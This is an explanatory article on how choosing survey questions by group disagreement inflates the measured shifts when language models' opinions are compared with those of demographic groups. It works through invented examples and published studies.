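# Choosing Test Items by Group Disagreement and What It Does to Claims About AI Alignment

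## What is a group gap, and what is an alignment shift?

Researchers often use public opinion surveys to study language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model survey questions, compare its answers with people's answers, and work out which group of people the model most resembles. Often they then change something, for instance by telling the model to answer as a conservative or as someone from Kenya, and check whether its answers moved toward that group's. Researchers who do this often keep only the questions on which groups disagree most. That choice changes the size of the shift they report, and sometimes what the shift means.

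### Three questions and two groups

Suppose a county council surveys 200 town residents and 150 rural residents about three proposals: opening the library on Sundays, spending more on road repair, and charging cars to enter the town centre. Each person answers "strongly support", "support", "oppose" or "strongly oppose". A researcher puts the same questions to a language model many times and records how often it picks each answer, then repeats this with an added instruction to answer as a rural resident would. Instructing a model to answer as a given group would, or from a given viewpoint, is called *steering*.

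These are the (invented) results, as percentages choosing each answer from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose":

| Item | Town residents | Rural residents | Model before steering | Model after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 30, 20, 20, 30 | 30, 20, 20, 30 | 40, 20, 20, 20 | 40, 20, 20, 20 |
| Roads | 20, 40, 30, 10 | 30, 40, 30, 0 | 10, 40, 30, 20 | 30, 30, 20, 20 |
| Car charge | 50, 30, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 20, 60 | 40, 40, 20, 0 | 20, 20, 30, 30 |

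Each question is an *item*. The *item pool* is all the items the researcher could have used, before dropping any. The residents' answers are the *reference data*. The *group gap* on an item is the distance between the two groups' answers to it. Town and rural residents have no gap on the library, a small one on roads and a large one on the car charge.

Most of this literature puts numbers on those words with the Wasserstein distance. If each group's answers are piles of sand on four spots, each one step from the next, the distance is the least carrying needed to turn one group's piles into the other's. Moving a tenth of the sand one step adds 0.1, and moving it three steps adds 0.3. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simpler formula for answers in a fixed order, which adds up the sizes of the differences between the two groups' running totals along the scale.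 On the car charge, the running totals are 50, 80 and 90% for town residents and 10, 20 and 40% for rural ones. The differences are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, so the distance is 1.5, meaning that an answer has to move a step and a half on average.

Answers on a four-point scale can differ by at most three steps, so dividing by three gives a group gap of 0.5 on the car charge, 0.1 on roads and 0 on the library. The car charge would count as a *divisive item* in this literature. A *selection rule* is the stated procedure for keeping or dropping items. The rule "keep every item with a group gap of at least 0.25" would keep only the car charge.

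### The alignment score

The same distance can compare a model with a group. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used it that way in building OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from American polls with the answers of 60 demographic groups. (They tested steering on only 500 of the questions, chosen as contentious.) Their alignment score is

alignment score = average over items of 1 − W / (N − 1)

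where W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the group's, and N is the number of answer options. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the model and the group sit at opposite ends of every scale. The formula has lasted: *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) applies it unchanged to whole countries.

Santurkar and colleagues had good reason to prefer this distance to simpler ones, because it accounts for how far apart answers are on the scale. Suppose every person surveyed answers "a great deal", while one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". Total variation distance, which *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) defines as the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, puts both models at the maximum distance from the public. With four options, the alignment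 score gives the first model 0.67 and the second 0. However, the score assumes that all steps on the scale are the same length. It treats going from "support" to "oppose" as no bigger a change than going from "strongly support" to "support", which not everyone will find natural. Refusals have no place on the scale, so Santurkar and colleagues left them out and compared them separately.

Here is the invented survey again, scored against the rural residents:

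| Item | Group gap | W before | Score before | W after | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 0.00 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Roads | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Car charge | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Before steering, the model's running totals for the car charge are 40, 80 and 100%, compared with 10, 20 and 40% for rural residents. The differences sum to 1.5, so the score is 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5. After steering, the model's totals are 20, 40 and 70%, the differences sum to 0.6, and the score rises to 0.8.

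The *alignment shift* is the change in the alignment score after someone prompts, trains or replaces the model. It is 0.13 over the whole pool, but would be 0.30 under the selection rule above, calculated from the same answers.

An alignment shift is how much closer a model's answers move to a group's answers, which can differ from how much the model's answers changed. In the invented survey, every answer that changed moved toward the rural residents, but real models' answers don't always move toward the group. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a cross-national survey of beliefs, to four models. When they asked GPT-5.4 how a person from a given country would answer, its answers moved by 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its distance from the people of that country fell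 only from 0.343 to 0.270, an alignment shift of 0.073. For Canada, the same kind of prompt moved another model, Qwen3-235B, 0.030 *farther* from Canadians.

This can happen when a model overshoots. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked an Anthropic model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, which rose to 73.9% when they asked how someone from Russia would answer. About 31% of Russians give that answer, so the model went from 30 points too low to 43 points too high on this option.

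A shift is also hard to interpret unless everything else about the test stays the same. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) had a small Mistral model reason before answering and compared its answers with the American public's by mean squared difference, where smaller is closer. Sampling the model's answers repeatedly gave a difference of 0.022, while taking only its most probable response gave 0.188. On the same measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. Changing only the sampling method therefore moved the model from well under the distance between Germany and Iran to more than twice that distance. A researcher who changed the sampling method and the prompt together could wrongly attribute the resulting shift to the prompt.

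"Alignment" here means closeness to a group's opinions, whereas elsewhere in AI research it usually means that a system does what its developers or users intend. Such closeness need not be desirable. Santurkar and colleagues point out that a higher score may mean "matching racist views", and that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model ought to score high. If a model's answers on the car charge shift toward those of rural residents, calling that shift an improvement requires a separate argument.

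### Split populations and group gaps

"Disagreement" can mean a difference between groups or a split within the whole population, and a selection rule based on one will pick different items from a rule based on the other. In the library example, 30% of residents strongly support Sunday opening and 30% strongly oppose it, but that split is the same in both groups, so opinion doesn't depend on where people live.

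Entropy is the usual measure of such a split. It is zero when everyone gives the same answer and, with four options, reaches its maximum of 2 bits when all four are equally common. Merging the two groups with equal weight gives 1.97 bits for the library item and 1.93 for the car charge item. Ranking items by entropy would therefore put the library item slightly ahead, although it has no group gap.

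Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Americans are split almost evenly on this question, but the parties barely differ. Americans are also split on whether they trust the United States to regulate AI, 44% to 47%, but 54% of Republicans trust it, compared with 36% of Democrats. Americans disagree less about China, which majorities of both parties distrust to regulate AI, with a small gap between them (81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats).

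One way to separate the two is to measure how much of the disagreement goes away once people are sorted into groups. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, another common measure of a group gap, is the entropy of the merged population minus the average entropy inside each group. It is 0 for the library and 0.30 bits for the car charge. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) reports a related quantity, the reduction in entropy as a share of the original entropy. That share is only 15% for the car charge, so most of the disagreement is within groups even on the most divisive item in the survey. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison for people who rate the safety of chatbot conversations. It divides the agreement inside a group by the group's agreement with everyone else, and a ratio near 1 means that group membership has little to do with who disagrees.

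Jensen–Shannon divergence has a limitation too, because it ignores the order of the answers. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Cultural Divergence Preservation* that their measure, which is based on this divergence, would not change if two countries swapped sides of the average. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) accordingly uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence, for unordered ones. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports both kinds of measure side by side. The choice matters because an item can rank high on one gap measure and middling on another.

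Confusing a split population with a group gap can also distort the alignment score. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave census questions to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. After they corrected for the order of the options, the models tended toward answering at random. The groups these models seemed to represent best were the ones whose answers were spread most evenly across the options. Similarly, in the invented survey, a model that picked at random on the car charge would score 0.77 with town residents and 0.73 with rural ones. It would appear slightly closer to town residents, although its answers reflected no view.

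### Sampling error in a gap

So far we have treated the survey figures as if they described the whole county, but the council asked only 350 people. The *true gap* is the one it would have found by asking everybody. The *observed gap* is the one it did find, which depends partly on who happened to answer.

That luck is larger than most readers would guess. Take a simple yes/no item on which both groups are split evenly, so that the true gap is zero. The standard error of the gap, meaning the typical size of its chance variation, is

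√(0.25/200 + 0.25/150) ≈ 0.054

or about 5.4 percentage points. Two groups with identical views will show an observed gap of about 4 points on average, and one time in twenty the gap will exceed 10.6 points. The eight-point party gap over China would not stand out from chance in groups this small.

A national poll's margin of error understates the uncertainty in a gap between groups. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for its June 2026 survey, in which 52% of Americans said they felt more concerned than excited about AI. That margin applies to a single percentage from 3,488 people. A gap is the difference between two percentages, each from a fraction of the sample, so it includes the errors of both. Dividing a survey into narrow groups quickly reduces the number of people in each. Some of the groups in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* could have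 as few as 15 respondents and others 350. On an evenly split yes/no item, the standard error of a percentage is 13 points with 15 respondents and 2.7 points with 350.

The same paper uses a bootstrap to estimate sampling error. It redraws each group's respondents at random from the originals 1,000 times, recalculates the distance to the model each time, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of results. Prabhakaran and colleagues instead shuffle the demographic labels among their raters and count how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones did. If they often do, the observed difference could easily be luck.

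Both checks are harder to interpret when there are many items. In a pool of 100 items with no true gap on any of them, about five will show a gap that looks significant at the usual threshold, which is why Prabhakaran and colleagues also report results corrected for the number of tests. A rule that keeps the items with the largest observed gaps will tend to select those five, and their gaps would mostly shrink on a second survey (regression to the mean).

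## Who picks test items by group disagreement, and why?

Choosing opinion questions because groups disagree on them goes back at least to OpinionQA in 2023. Most researchers who do this explain why in a sentence or two, and some of those explanations are unconvincing when read closely.

### OpinionQA's 500 questions

Santurkar and colleagues took their 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls on subjects such as guns, privacy and family life. They used all of them to test whose opinions the models' answers reflected by default, and a subset of 500 "highly contentious" questions for the steering test. They explain in one sentence of an appendix that they chose this subset by picking questions "where the subgroups under consideration frequently disagree".

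Readers can't tell from that sentence which pairs of groups counted, how large a gap had to be, or how often was often enough, so nobody could rebuild the list from it alone. The steering test covered 22 groups, among them Southerners, men, Democrats, Hindus and people earning under $30,000. That makes 231 pairs, and a question that splits Democrats from Republicans may not split men from women. Santurkar and colleagues don't explain the switch either, but it was probably because if Southerners and Northeasterners answer a question alike, a model's answer can't show whether it followed an instruction to answer as a Southerner.

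They steered the models in three ways, by adding an answer to an earlier survey question (such as "Democrat") to the prompt, by adding a short self-description, or by telling the model to pretend to be a member of the group. For each question, they kept the method that brought the model closest to the group. This favors steering because the steered model got three attempts per question and the unsteered model got one. Even prompts that changed the answers at random would have shown some gain.

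Steering moved eight of the nine models somewhat closer to the groups, but not ada, the smallest. In most cases a model's scores for all the groups rose by about the same factor, so a model that began closer to one group than another stayed that way, and none of the disparities between groups disappeared. The steered and unsteered scores came from the same 500 questions, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But nobody steered the models on the other 998, so the size of the gain is known only for the contentious third of the pool.

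### How the subset travelled

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) reused the data and drew 100 of the 500 questions at random for *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. The random draw added no further selection but kept the effects of the earlier one. They also cut the groups from 22 to six: Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and White Americans. A question chosen for the 500 because, say, Hindus and atheists disagree on it could still be among the 100, although neither group was in the new test. The questions may therefore be much less divisive for these six groups than the word "contentious" suggests.

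Meister and colleagues also trimmed GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues' cross-national question set, to the 100 questions with the most disagreement between pairs of countries. They write that they measured this disagreement by the distance between the text embeddings of the questions. A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. It depends on the question's wording, not on anyone's answers, so the rule as written can't detect disagreement. They may have misdescribed what they did.

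Their third set of items was not chosen for disagreement. They took 235 books from a New York Times selection of the best of the past two decades and asked 346 people how likely they would be to read them. Models matched groups less well on books than on political and cultural questions, and steering helped less. Meister and colleagues conclude that simulating people's tastes is harder for models than simulating their politics. That may be right, but the political and cultural questions, unlike the books, had been picked for disagreement, and steering can make less difference where Democrats and Republicans want to read the same books.

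*Speak vs. Know* (October 2026), which reuses the sets from Meister and colleagues, describes OpinionQA as "100 contentious" questions on which subgroups "frequently disagree". This description keeps the 2023 wording but omits that the pool originally held 1,498 questions and was cut twice.

It is unclear whether *Reward Model Perspectives* selected its questions by group disagreement. It tests reward models, which score another model's answers during training in place of human raters, on 493 OpinionQA questions "with ordinal choices". Its description of the data doesn't explain why it uses only 493 of the 1,498 questions, but the number is close to 500, so they may come mostly from the 500 contentious questions. Steering had almost no effect on these models, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15. This negative result is stronger if the 493 are mostly contentious questions than if they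 are a cross-section of the pool, because steering has the most room to change answers on contentious questions.

### Selection rules from 2026

Johnson (2026) is more explicit in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney. The thesis introduces the World Values Benchmark, which Johnson developed at Google in 2022 on models that the company has since withdrawn. The benchmark compares a model's answers to questions from the World Values Survey with those of people in ten countries. Johnson left out questions that showed "little cross-national variance" and others that captured experience more than values, and kept questions on three grounds.

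Ten of the questions define the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, a standard chart that places countries on two axes, from traditional to secular values and from emphasising survival to emphasising self-expression. Others, such as whether people believe in hell, have a correlation above 0.75 with one of those axes. Johnson also favoured questions on which the United States diverges sharply from comparable countries, which the thesis calls "strategic differentiators". The final benchmark has 22 questions.

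The rule about the United States has the clearest rationale in this literature. An earlier chapter of the thesis examined GPT-3 for American values, and Johnson wanted to know whether other models reproduce them. If Americans and Australians answer a question the same way, a model that gives the same answer might have learned it from either group. Only questions that Americans answer differently from other groups can distinguish American influence. The results therefore show how American a model is only on subjects where Americans are unusual, not how American it is overall. The thesis also sets no threshold for how far the answers must diverge.

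Researchers at AI companies also choose test items this way. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a project led from Microsoft Research Asia, Yao, Hwang and colleagues collected value judgments from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They argue that generic or neutral questions may reveal little about a culture's values. Their candidate questions came from about 450,000 source records, mostly real conversations between people and chatbots, and participants answered more than 6,000 questions about concrete situations.

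Language models did much of the filtering in between. They first removed questions whose answers depend on facts and questions that people would rarely face in real life. Then several models answered each remaining question while playing members of the target culture and of six other cultures. A question stayed in the set only if it allowed more than one defensible ordering of values and if the answers for different cultures differed enough in their values, stances or justifications. After a further check against theories of values, the human participants scored questions for importance to their culture, real-life plausibility, and how far their culture's judgments would differ from those of others. If a question scored below 4 on any of these, they picked another.

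This procedure relies on the models' role-play for a guess at the group gap and on the participants for a belief about it, but never measures the gap in the sense used so far. The guess is the weaker part, because Yao and colleagues find that models are poor substitutes for real members of a culture. When models imitated people from these countries, they understated the variety within each country and matched what participants thought their community believed better than what the participants believed themselves. A filter built on such imitations will tend to pass questions on which cultures famously differ and drop questions on which they differ in ways few people have written about. The participants could reject questions that the models had wrongly passed, but could not restore those the models had wrongly dropped.

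In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) chose questions by a different sort of disagreement, that between language models. They ran 595 simulations of social networks made up entirely of language models, and surveyed the members as they talked to each other. They wanted questions that would make changes of opinion "as clear as possible", and conjectured that an evenly split population would show such changes better than one with a large majority. From 42 two-option questions, written partly by people and partly by Google's Gemini, they kept the two with the highest entropy and, for contrast, the one with the lowest. The two high-entropy questions were whether it should be legal to train AI on copyrighted material and whether it is acceptable to enhance human intelligence by genetic engineering. Both split the simulated population about 48 to 52.

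Selecting by entropy doesn't involve groups, so it doesn't measure a gap between them. It also can't distinguish a population split between firm answers on each side from one in which each model is undecided. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they select for divisiveness "or indecisiveness". Their ranking suggests that the problem is serious. "Would you rather vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris?" came 3rd of 42, while the same question with the names reversed came 40th. A question about whether to vote for Bob or John, about whom the models had no information, ranked above one about whether human activity is the main cause of climate change. The ranking also depended heavily on which language model they used, so they chose the questions from one model's answers and used the same questions for all the others, which may have been less divided on them.

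Some researchers choose test items by which side each group's majority takes. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), for example, compares the majority position of very liberal Democrats with that of very conservative Republicans.

### Studies that keep the whole pool

Other researchers don't select questions by group disagreement. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. They kept all 47 questions about values and opinions that were not specific to one country. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) similarly keeps World Values Survey questions that make sense in every country and don't depend on an earlier answer.

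*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) takes the opposite approach to OpinionQA. Its 84 questions on American politics exclude any that overlap too closely with the demographic descriptions in the prompt, such as one asking for a person's political leaning. Groups would differ enormously on that question, but a model told to answer as a conservative can get it right by repeating the prompt, so a large gap between groups doesn't guarantee that a question tests anything.

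Even Wightman and colleagues could not keep every question, because some models refused to answer some of them. To compare all ten models equally, they dropped eight questions that at least one model would not answer, mostly on controversial topics or specific institutions. The refusals in effect selected against divisive items. One version of Mistral Medium 3.5 had answered every question, and its average alignment score fell from 0.614 to 0.584 without the eight, although none of its answers had changed. That drop is about three times the gap in alignment that the study found between women and men.

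The choice of questions also changed one of the study's main conclusions. On the questions all the models answered, a respondent's country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in how well a model matched that person, at least as much as 15 social and demographic characteristics combined. On 21 questions about abstract personal values, country explained much less for most of the models. Wightman and colleagues don't think either set is the correct one. They argue that broad questions may mainly measure a country's political climate, but that a test restricted to abstract values could make two people with opposite views on practical matters look equally close to a model.

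### The case for divisive items

The best argument for selecting by group gap is statistical. Go back to the county survey, and suppose that the researcher only wants to know where the model stands between the two groups. Call its position *p*, with 0 meaning that it answers like town residents and 1 meaning that it answers like rural ones. On an item where the group averages are δ points apart, the model's expected answer is

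town average + *p*δ

The answer the researcher observes also contains some noise, with a standard deviation of *s* points. To estimate *p*, the researcher subtracts the town average from the observed answer and divides by δ. The division applies to the noise as well, so the estimate has a variance of

*s*² / δ²

When the gap is zero, the formula rightly gives no estimate, because an item on which the groups agree can't show which of them a model follows. When the gap is small, the estimate is nearly worthless. Suppose that *s* is 10 points and that the model answers exactly like town residents. Noise alone will place the model beyond the rural residents about one time in five on an item with an 8-point gap, but only about one time in 700 on an item with a 30-point gap.

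The variance depends on the square of the gap, so the advantage of a larger gap grows quickly. One item with a 30-point gap provides as much information about *p* as about 14 items with an 8-point gap, since (30/8)² ≈ 14. If 20 items in a pool of 100 have a 30-point gap and the other 80 have an 8-point gap, a researcher who uses only the 20 divisive items does a fifth of the work and still gets 78% of the information.

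However, this is an argument for giving divisive items more weight, and dropping the rest is only a crude way of doing that. With *s* at 10 points, here is the typical error in the estimate of *p* for that pool:

| Items used | Typical error in *p* |
|---|---|
| 20 divisive items only | 0.075 |
| All 100, equal weights | 0.113 |
| All 100, weighted by squared gap | 0.066 |

Adding the 80 weak items and giving every item equal weight makes the estimate worse, which is presumably what researchers mean when they call such items uninformative. Adding them with the right weights improves it slightly, so the only reason to drop items altogether is to save time or money. That reason is strong for Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, whose simulations each took between 2 and 11 hours on an expensive processor, and for anyone who has to pay people to answer. It is much weaker when the test consists of putting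 survey questions to a model. Wightman and colleagues asked ten models every question 20 times, which comes to roughly 10,000 short queries.

### What the argument takes for granted

The calculation treats δ as the true gap, so an item is less useful than calculated if sampling error inflated its observed gap.

It also gives every item the same noise. Divisive items may well be noisier, because developers train models to be careful on them. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21% of the time on the full set of questions and 12% once the eight troublesome ones were removed. Reversing Trump and Harris moved the simulated vote for Harris from 52% to 85%. If an item with a 30-point gap has three times the noise of an item with an 8-point gap, its advantage falls from 14 to about 1.6. Asking the same question many times won't help much, because repetition averages out the randomness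 in a model's answers but not the effects of wording and order.

The most doubtful assumption is that *p* is the same on every item. The formula pools items as if they all measured a single position between town and country. Santurkar and colleagues checked something close to this by finding which group each model matched best on each of 23 topics. On average, the group that a model matched best overall was also its best match on only 39% to 62% of topics, depending on the model. Even models that leaned liberal overall gave answers closer to those of conservatives on religion. When *p* varies like this, divisive items give a precise estimate of a model's position on divisive subjects, but its position on other subjects could be different.

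Where these assumptions roughly hold, researchers can use divisive items to support claims about direction, such as that a model is closer to Republicans than to Democrats, or that an instruction moved it from one group toward the other. Johnson's question about American values is of this type if the comparison is with particular countries. With 22 groups, the argument applies to one pair at a time, and each pair would need its own list of items.

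Choosing items by group disagreement does not support claims about how closely a model matches a group, which is what an alignment score measures. In the county survey, the library question has a group gap of zero, so it contributes nothing to an estimate of *p*. Yet the model's answers to it were 0.3 of a step away from those of rural residents, both before and after steering, and that error is as much a part of the mismatch as any error on the car charge. OpinionQA's steering test measures closeness with items suited to a question about direction.

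## How much of a measured shift comes from the items rather than the model?

Even if a researcher could survey everybody and so knew every group gap exactly, the choice of items would still change the measured shift. An instruction can bring a model closer to a group by at most the original distance between them, and on most survey questions the groups are not far apart.

### The scale effect

Take an item on which groups A and B are a distance *G* apart, on the scale from 0 to 1. A model answers exactly as group B does. After someone tells it to answer as group A, its answer percentages move a fraction κ (kappa) of the way from B's to A's. If κ is 0, the instruction had no effect, and if κ is 1, the model now matches A. The model's distance from A falls from *G* to (1 − κ)*G*, so the alignment shift is

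*G* − (1 − κ)*G* = κ*G*

The result is the same for a model that starts partway between the groups, as long as it moves toward A by κ times the gap and doesn't go past it.

Suppose κ is 0.3 on every item in a pool of 100, and the mean gap in the pool is 0.08. The shift over the whole pool is 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024. If the ten most divisive items have a mean gap of 0.30, a researcher who keeps only those will report a shift of 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09. This is almost four times as large, although the model followed the instruction equally well on all 100 items.

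It is accurate to report that "on the ten questions that divide the parties most, the instruction brought the model 0.09 closer to Republicans," and for someone building an election guide, that may be the more useful number. The 0.09 is misleading if it is reported without mentioning those ten questions or compared with a figure from another pool. For example, a second model with a shift of only 0.05 over all 100 items would look less responsive, but it has followed the instruction about twice as well as the first, because its κ is 0.05/0.08, or 0.63.

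Comparisons between models on the same items are safer. Suppose one model has a κ of 0.3 and another has 0.15, and each model's κ is the same on every item. The first will then show twice the shift of the second whichever items the researcher keeps, so selection inflates both shifts without changing which is larger.

In Meister and colleagues' test, steering helped less with books than with politics. If the groups differed a quarter as much about books as about politics, the same κ would produce a quarter of the gain.

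### How large group gaps usually are

*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) helps show how unusual a gap of 0.30 is. It compared groups of people on 22 measures from the World Values Survey, including personal values, trust in science and attitudes to domestic violence, using answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries. For each pair of groups, it estimated the overlap, meaning the share of answers that the two groups have in common.

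| Groups compared | Average overlap | Least similar pair | Difference in averages for that pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 84% | Pakistan and the Netherlands, on sexual and personal morality | 0.56 |
| Religions | 91% | Evangelicals and Hindus, on domestic violence | 0.20 |
| Age groups | 96% | Born by 1946 and born after 1990, on wanting an exciting life | 0.27 |
| Education levels | 96% | Lowest and highest, on sexual and personal morality | 0.16 |
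| Income groups | 96% | Second lowest and highest, on left–right politics | 0.15 |
| Women and men | 97% | On wanting an exciting life | 0.08 |

The last column is the difference between the two groups' average answers, divided by the length of the scale. The Wasserstein distance is always at least as large as this difference.

A subset of items with a mean gap of 0.30 is extreme by this standard. It exceeds the difference for the least similar pair in every row except countries. Even among countries, it is close to the widest difference on trust in science, 0.32 between India and Libya. Out of 41,821 comparisons, Hanel and colleagues found only 274, all between countries, in which two groups shared less than half their answers and had medians more than half the scale apart.

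Overlap as a measure emphasizes similarity, which Hanel and colleagues openly want to stress. Two groups that differ by what psychologists conventionally call a large effect still overlap by 69%. Many of the 22 measures also average several questions, and a single question can divide people more sharply than the average does. The table has no row for political parties, the subject of much of the research on language models. *Leavers and Remainers after the Brexit referendum* (Hanel and Wolf, 2019) covers a political split, comparing people who had voted to leave the European Union with people who had voted to stay. The two groups overlapped by 90% on average, and by more than half even on the subjects that commentators commonly use to show how they differ, such as prejudice against immigrants.

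Older work on values supports the same conclusion. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) used three data sets that each measured values differently, the largest of which covered 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Of the values they studied, only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value shared within a culture but not across cultures.

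The scale effect can also distort comparisons where nobody has selected items, because gaps differ so much between kinds of group. In Hanel and colleagues' data, the medians of two countries differ by 14% of the scale on average, and those of women and men by 3%. A model with a κ of 0.3 for every group would therefore gain roughly 0.04 when steered from one nationality to another and 0.01 when steered from one sex to the other. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model represents nationalities better than it represents women and men.

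### When one group's gain is another's loss

Steering a model toward one group usually takes it away from another, and on divisive items the two changes can be exactly equal. Take the running totals along the answer scale for group A, for group B and for the model. If the model's total lies between the other two at some point on the scale, its distance to A's total plus its distance to B's total equals the distance between A and B. If that is true all along the scale, adding up the points gives

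*W*(model, A) + *W*(model, B) = *W*(A, B)

so the two alignment scores always add up to 2 − *G*. Whatever the model gains with A, it loses with B. A paper that reports a model as having moved 0.09 toward Republicans and, as a further finding, 0.09 away from Democrats may have found one thing and counted it twice.

The identity also limits how well a model can score. If a model is between the two groups, its average score with them is 1 − *G*/2, which is 0.96 on an item with a gap of 0.08 and 0.85 on an item with a gap of 0.30. So selecting divisive items makes shifts look larger and makes such a model look less aligned with people in general.

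Outside the gap, the model can get closer to both groups at once. This happened in the invented county survey, where the researcher steered the model toward rural residents:

| Item | Group gap | Change in score, rural residents | Change in score, town residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Roads | 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| Car charge | 0.50 | +0.30 | −0.23 |
| Average | 0.20 | +0.13 | −0.07 |

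Before steering, the model was less keen on road repair than either group, so a move toward rural residents was also a move toward town residents. On the car charge it started close to town residents and ended between the groups. (The gain and the loss there are not quite equal because the model at first never answered "strongly oppose", which put it slightly outside the gap at that end of the scale.)

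Over the whole pool, town residents lost half as much as rural residents gained. On the car charge alone, they lost more than three-quarters as much. When two groups' answers are far apart, the model's answer has more room to fall between them, where moving toward one group means moving away from the other. A test made of divisive items will therefore tend to make alignment look like a trade-off between groups. On items with small gaps, most of the error is distance from both groups, so reducing it brings the model closer to both.

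Both the identity and the scale effect assume a model that spreads its answers over the options roughly as a population does, but many current models don't. When Wightman and colleagues repeated each question 20 times, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77% of the questions, GPT-5.5 on 54%, and DeepSeek V4 on 15%.

When a model always gives one answer, its running total jumps from 0 to 100%, which puts it outside both groups' totals. Suppose the model always picks "strongly support" on the car charge, and steering moves it one step, to "support". Its score with rural residents rises by 0.27, but its score with town residents doesn't change, because exactly half of them chose "strongly support". A second step, to "oppose", raises the rural score by 0.20 and lowers the town score by 0.20. The last step, to "strongly oppose", raises the rural score by 0.07 and lowers the town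 score by 0.27. The gap between the groups is 0.5 throughout, so for a model like this κ*G* can at best give an average over many items, and it predicts the shift on any one item poorly.

### Correlations and standardised effects

Some researchers summarise steering with a correlation or a standardised effect instead of a raw shift. Choosing items by group disagreement inflates these measures too, through a mechanism psychologists have known about for decades.

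Group A's average answer minus group B's is positive on some items and negative on others, so choosing the divisive items keeps both ends of the range and drops the middle. Psychologists often do this with people, for example by testing only the most and least extraverted quarters of a sample. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, trace the practice back at least to Alfred Binet, who in 1900 compared the five most intelligent children in a class of 32 with the six least intelligent.

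Imagine plotting each item's signed gap against how far the model's average answer moved on that item. The slope of the line through the points is κ. The squared correlation, meaning the share of the variation in movement that the gaps account for, is

*r*² = κ²*V* / (κ²*V* + *s*²)

where *V* is the variance of the signed gaps and *s* is the standard deviation of everything else that moves the model, such as quirks of wording. Dropping the middle raises *V* and leaves κ and *s* alone. The correlation therefore rises while the slope stays where it was.

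The next table shows the results for a pool whose signed gaps follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.10, so the average absolute gap is 0.08. κ is 0.3 and *s* is 0.06. Cohen's *d* is the average movement toward the target group divided by the standard deviation of that movement across items.

| Items kept | Average gap | Slope | Average movement | Correlation | Cohen's *d* |
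|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Most divisive half | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.038 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Most divisive tenth | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.062 | 0.72 | 1.01 |

By the usual conventions, an effect of 0.5 is medium and one of 0.8 is large. So the same model's effect goes from fairly small to large, and the share of its movement explained by the gaps rises from 20% to 52%.

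Preacher and colleagues (2005) found the same pattern in simulated data when they kept only the outer thirds or quarters of a sample. In a later summary, *Extreme Groups Designs*, Preacher (2015) wrote that the inflation is worst for correlations near 0.5 and fades toward 0 and 1. Preacher and colleagues firmly advised researchers who have selected extremes not to present a standardised effect as a description of the population, compare such effects with one another or pool them in a meta-analysis. Researchers should use the full range of data or report the raw slope. The 2005 paper also quotes the statistician Leonard Feldt, who warned in 1961 that the method "can easily lead the experimenter to exaggerate the importance of trivial results".

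Someone who knows how widely the gaps vary in the whole pool can undo the inflation. If *u* is the standard deviation of the gaps in the pool divided by their standard deviation in the subset, then

*r*(pool) = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

For the most divisive tenth, *u* is 0.48, and the formula turns 0.72 back into 0.45. Karl Pearson published a formula of this kind in 1903. A century later, Preacher and colleagues had not seen anyone apply it in a recent extreme-groups study.

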